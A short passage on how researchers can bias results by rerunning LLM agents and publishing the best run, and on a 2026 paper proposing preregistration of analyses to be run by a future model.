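Researchers can also introduce the bias themselves by running an agent many times and publishing the best run. Researchers in other sciences guard against this by registering their analysis before they see the results. That offers less protection when a language model can cheaply finish the analysis before anyone registers it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis that a future model will run, so that they can't try it first.
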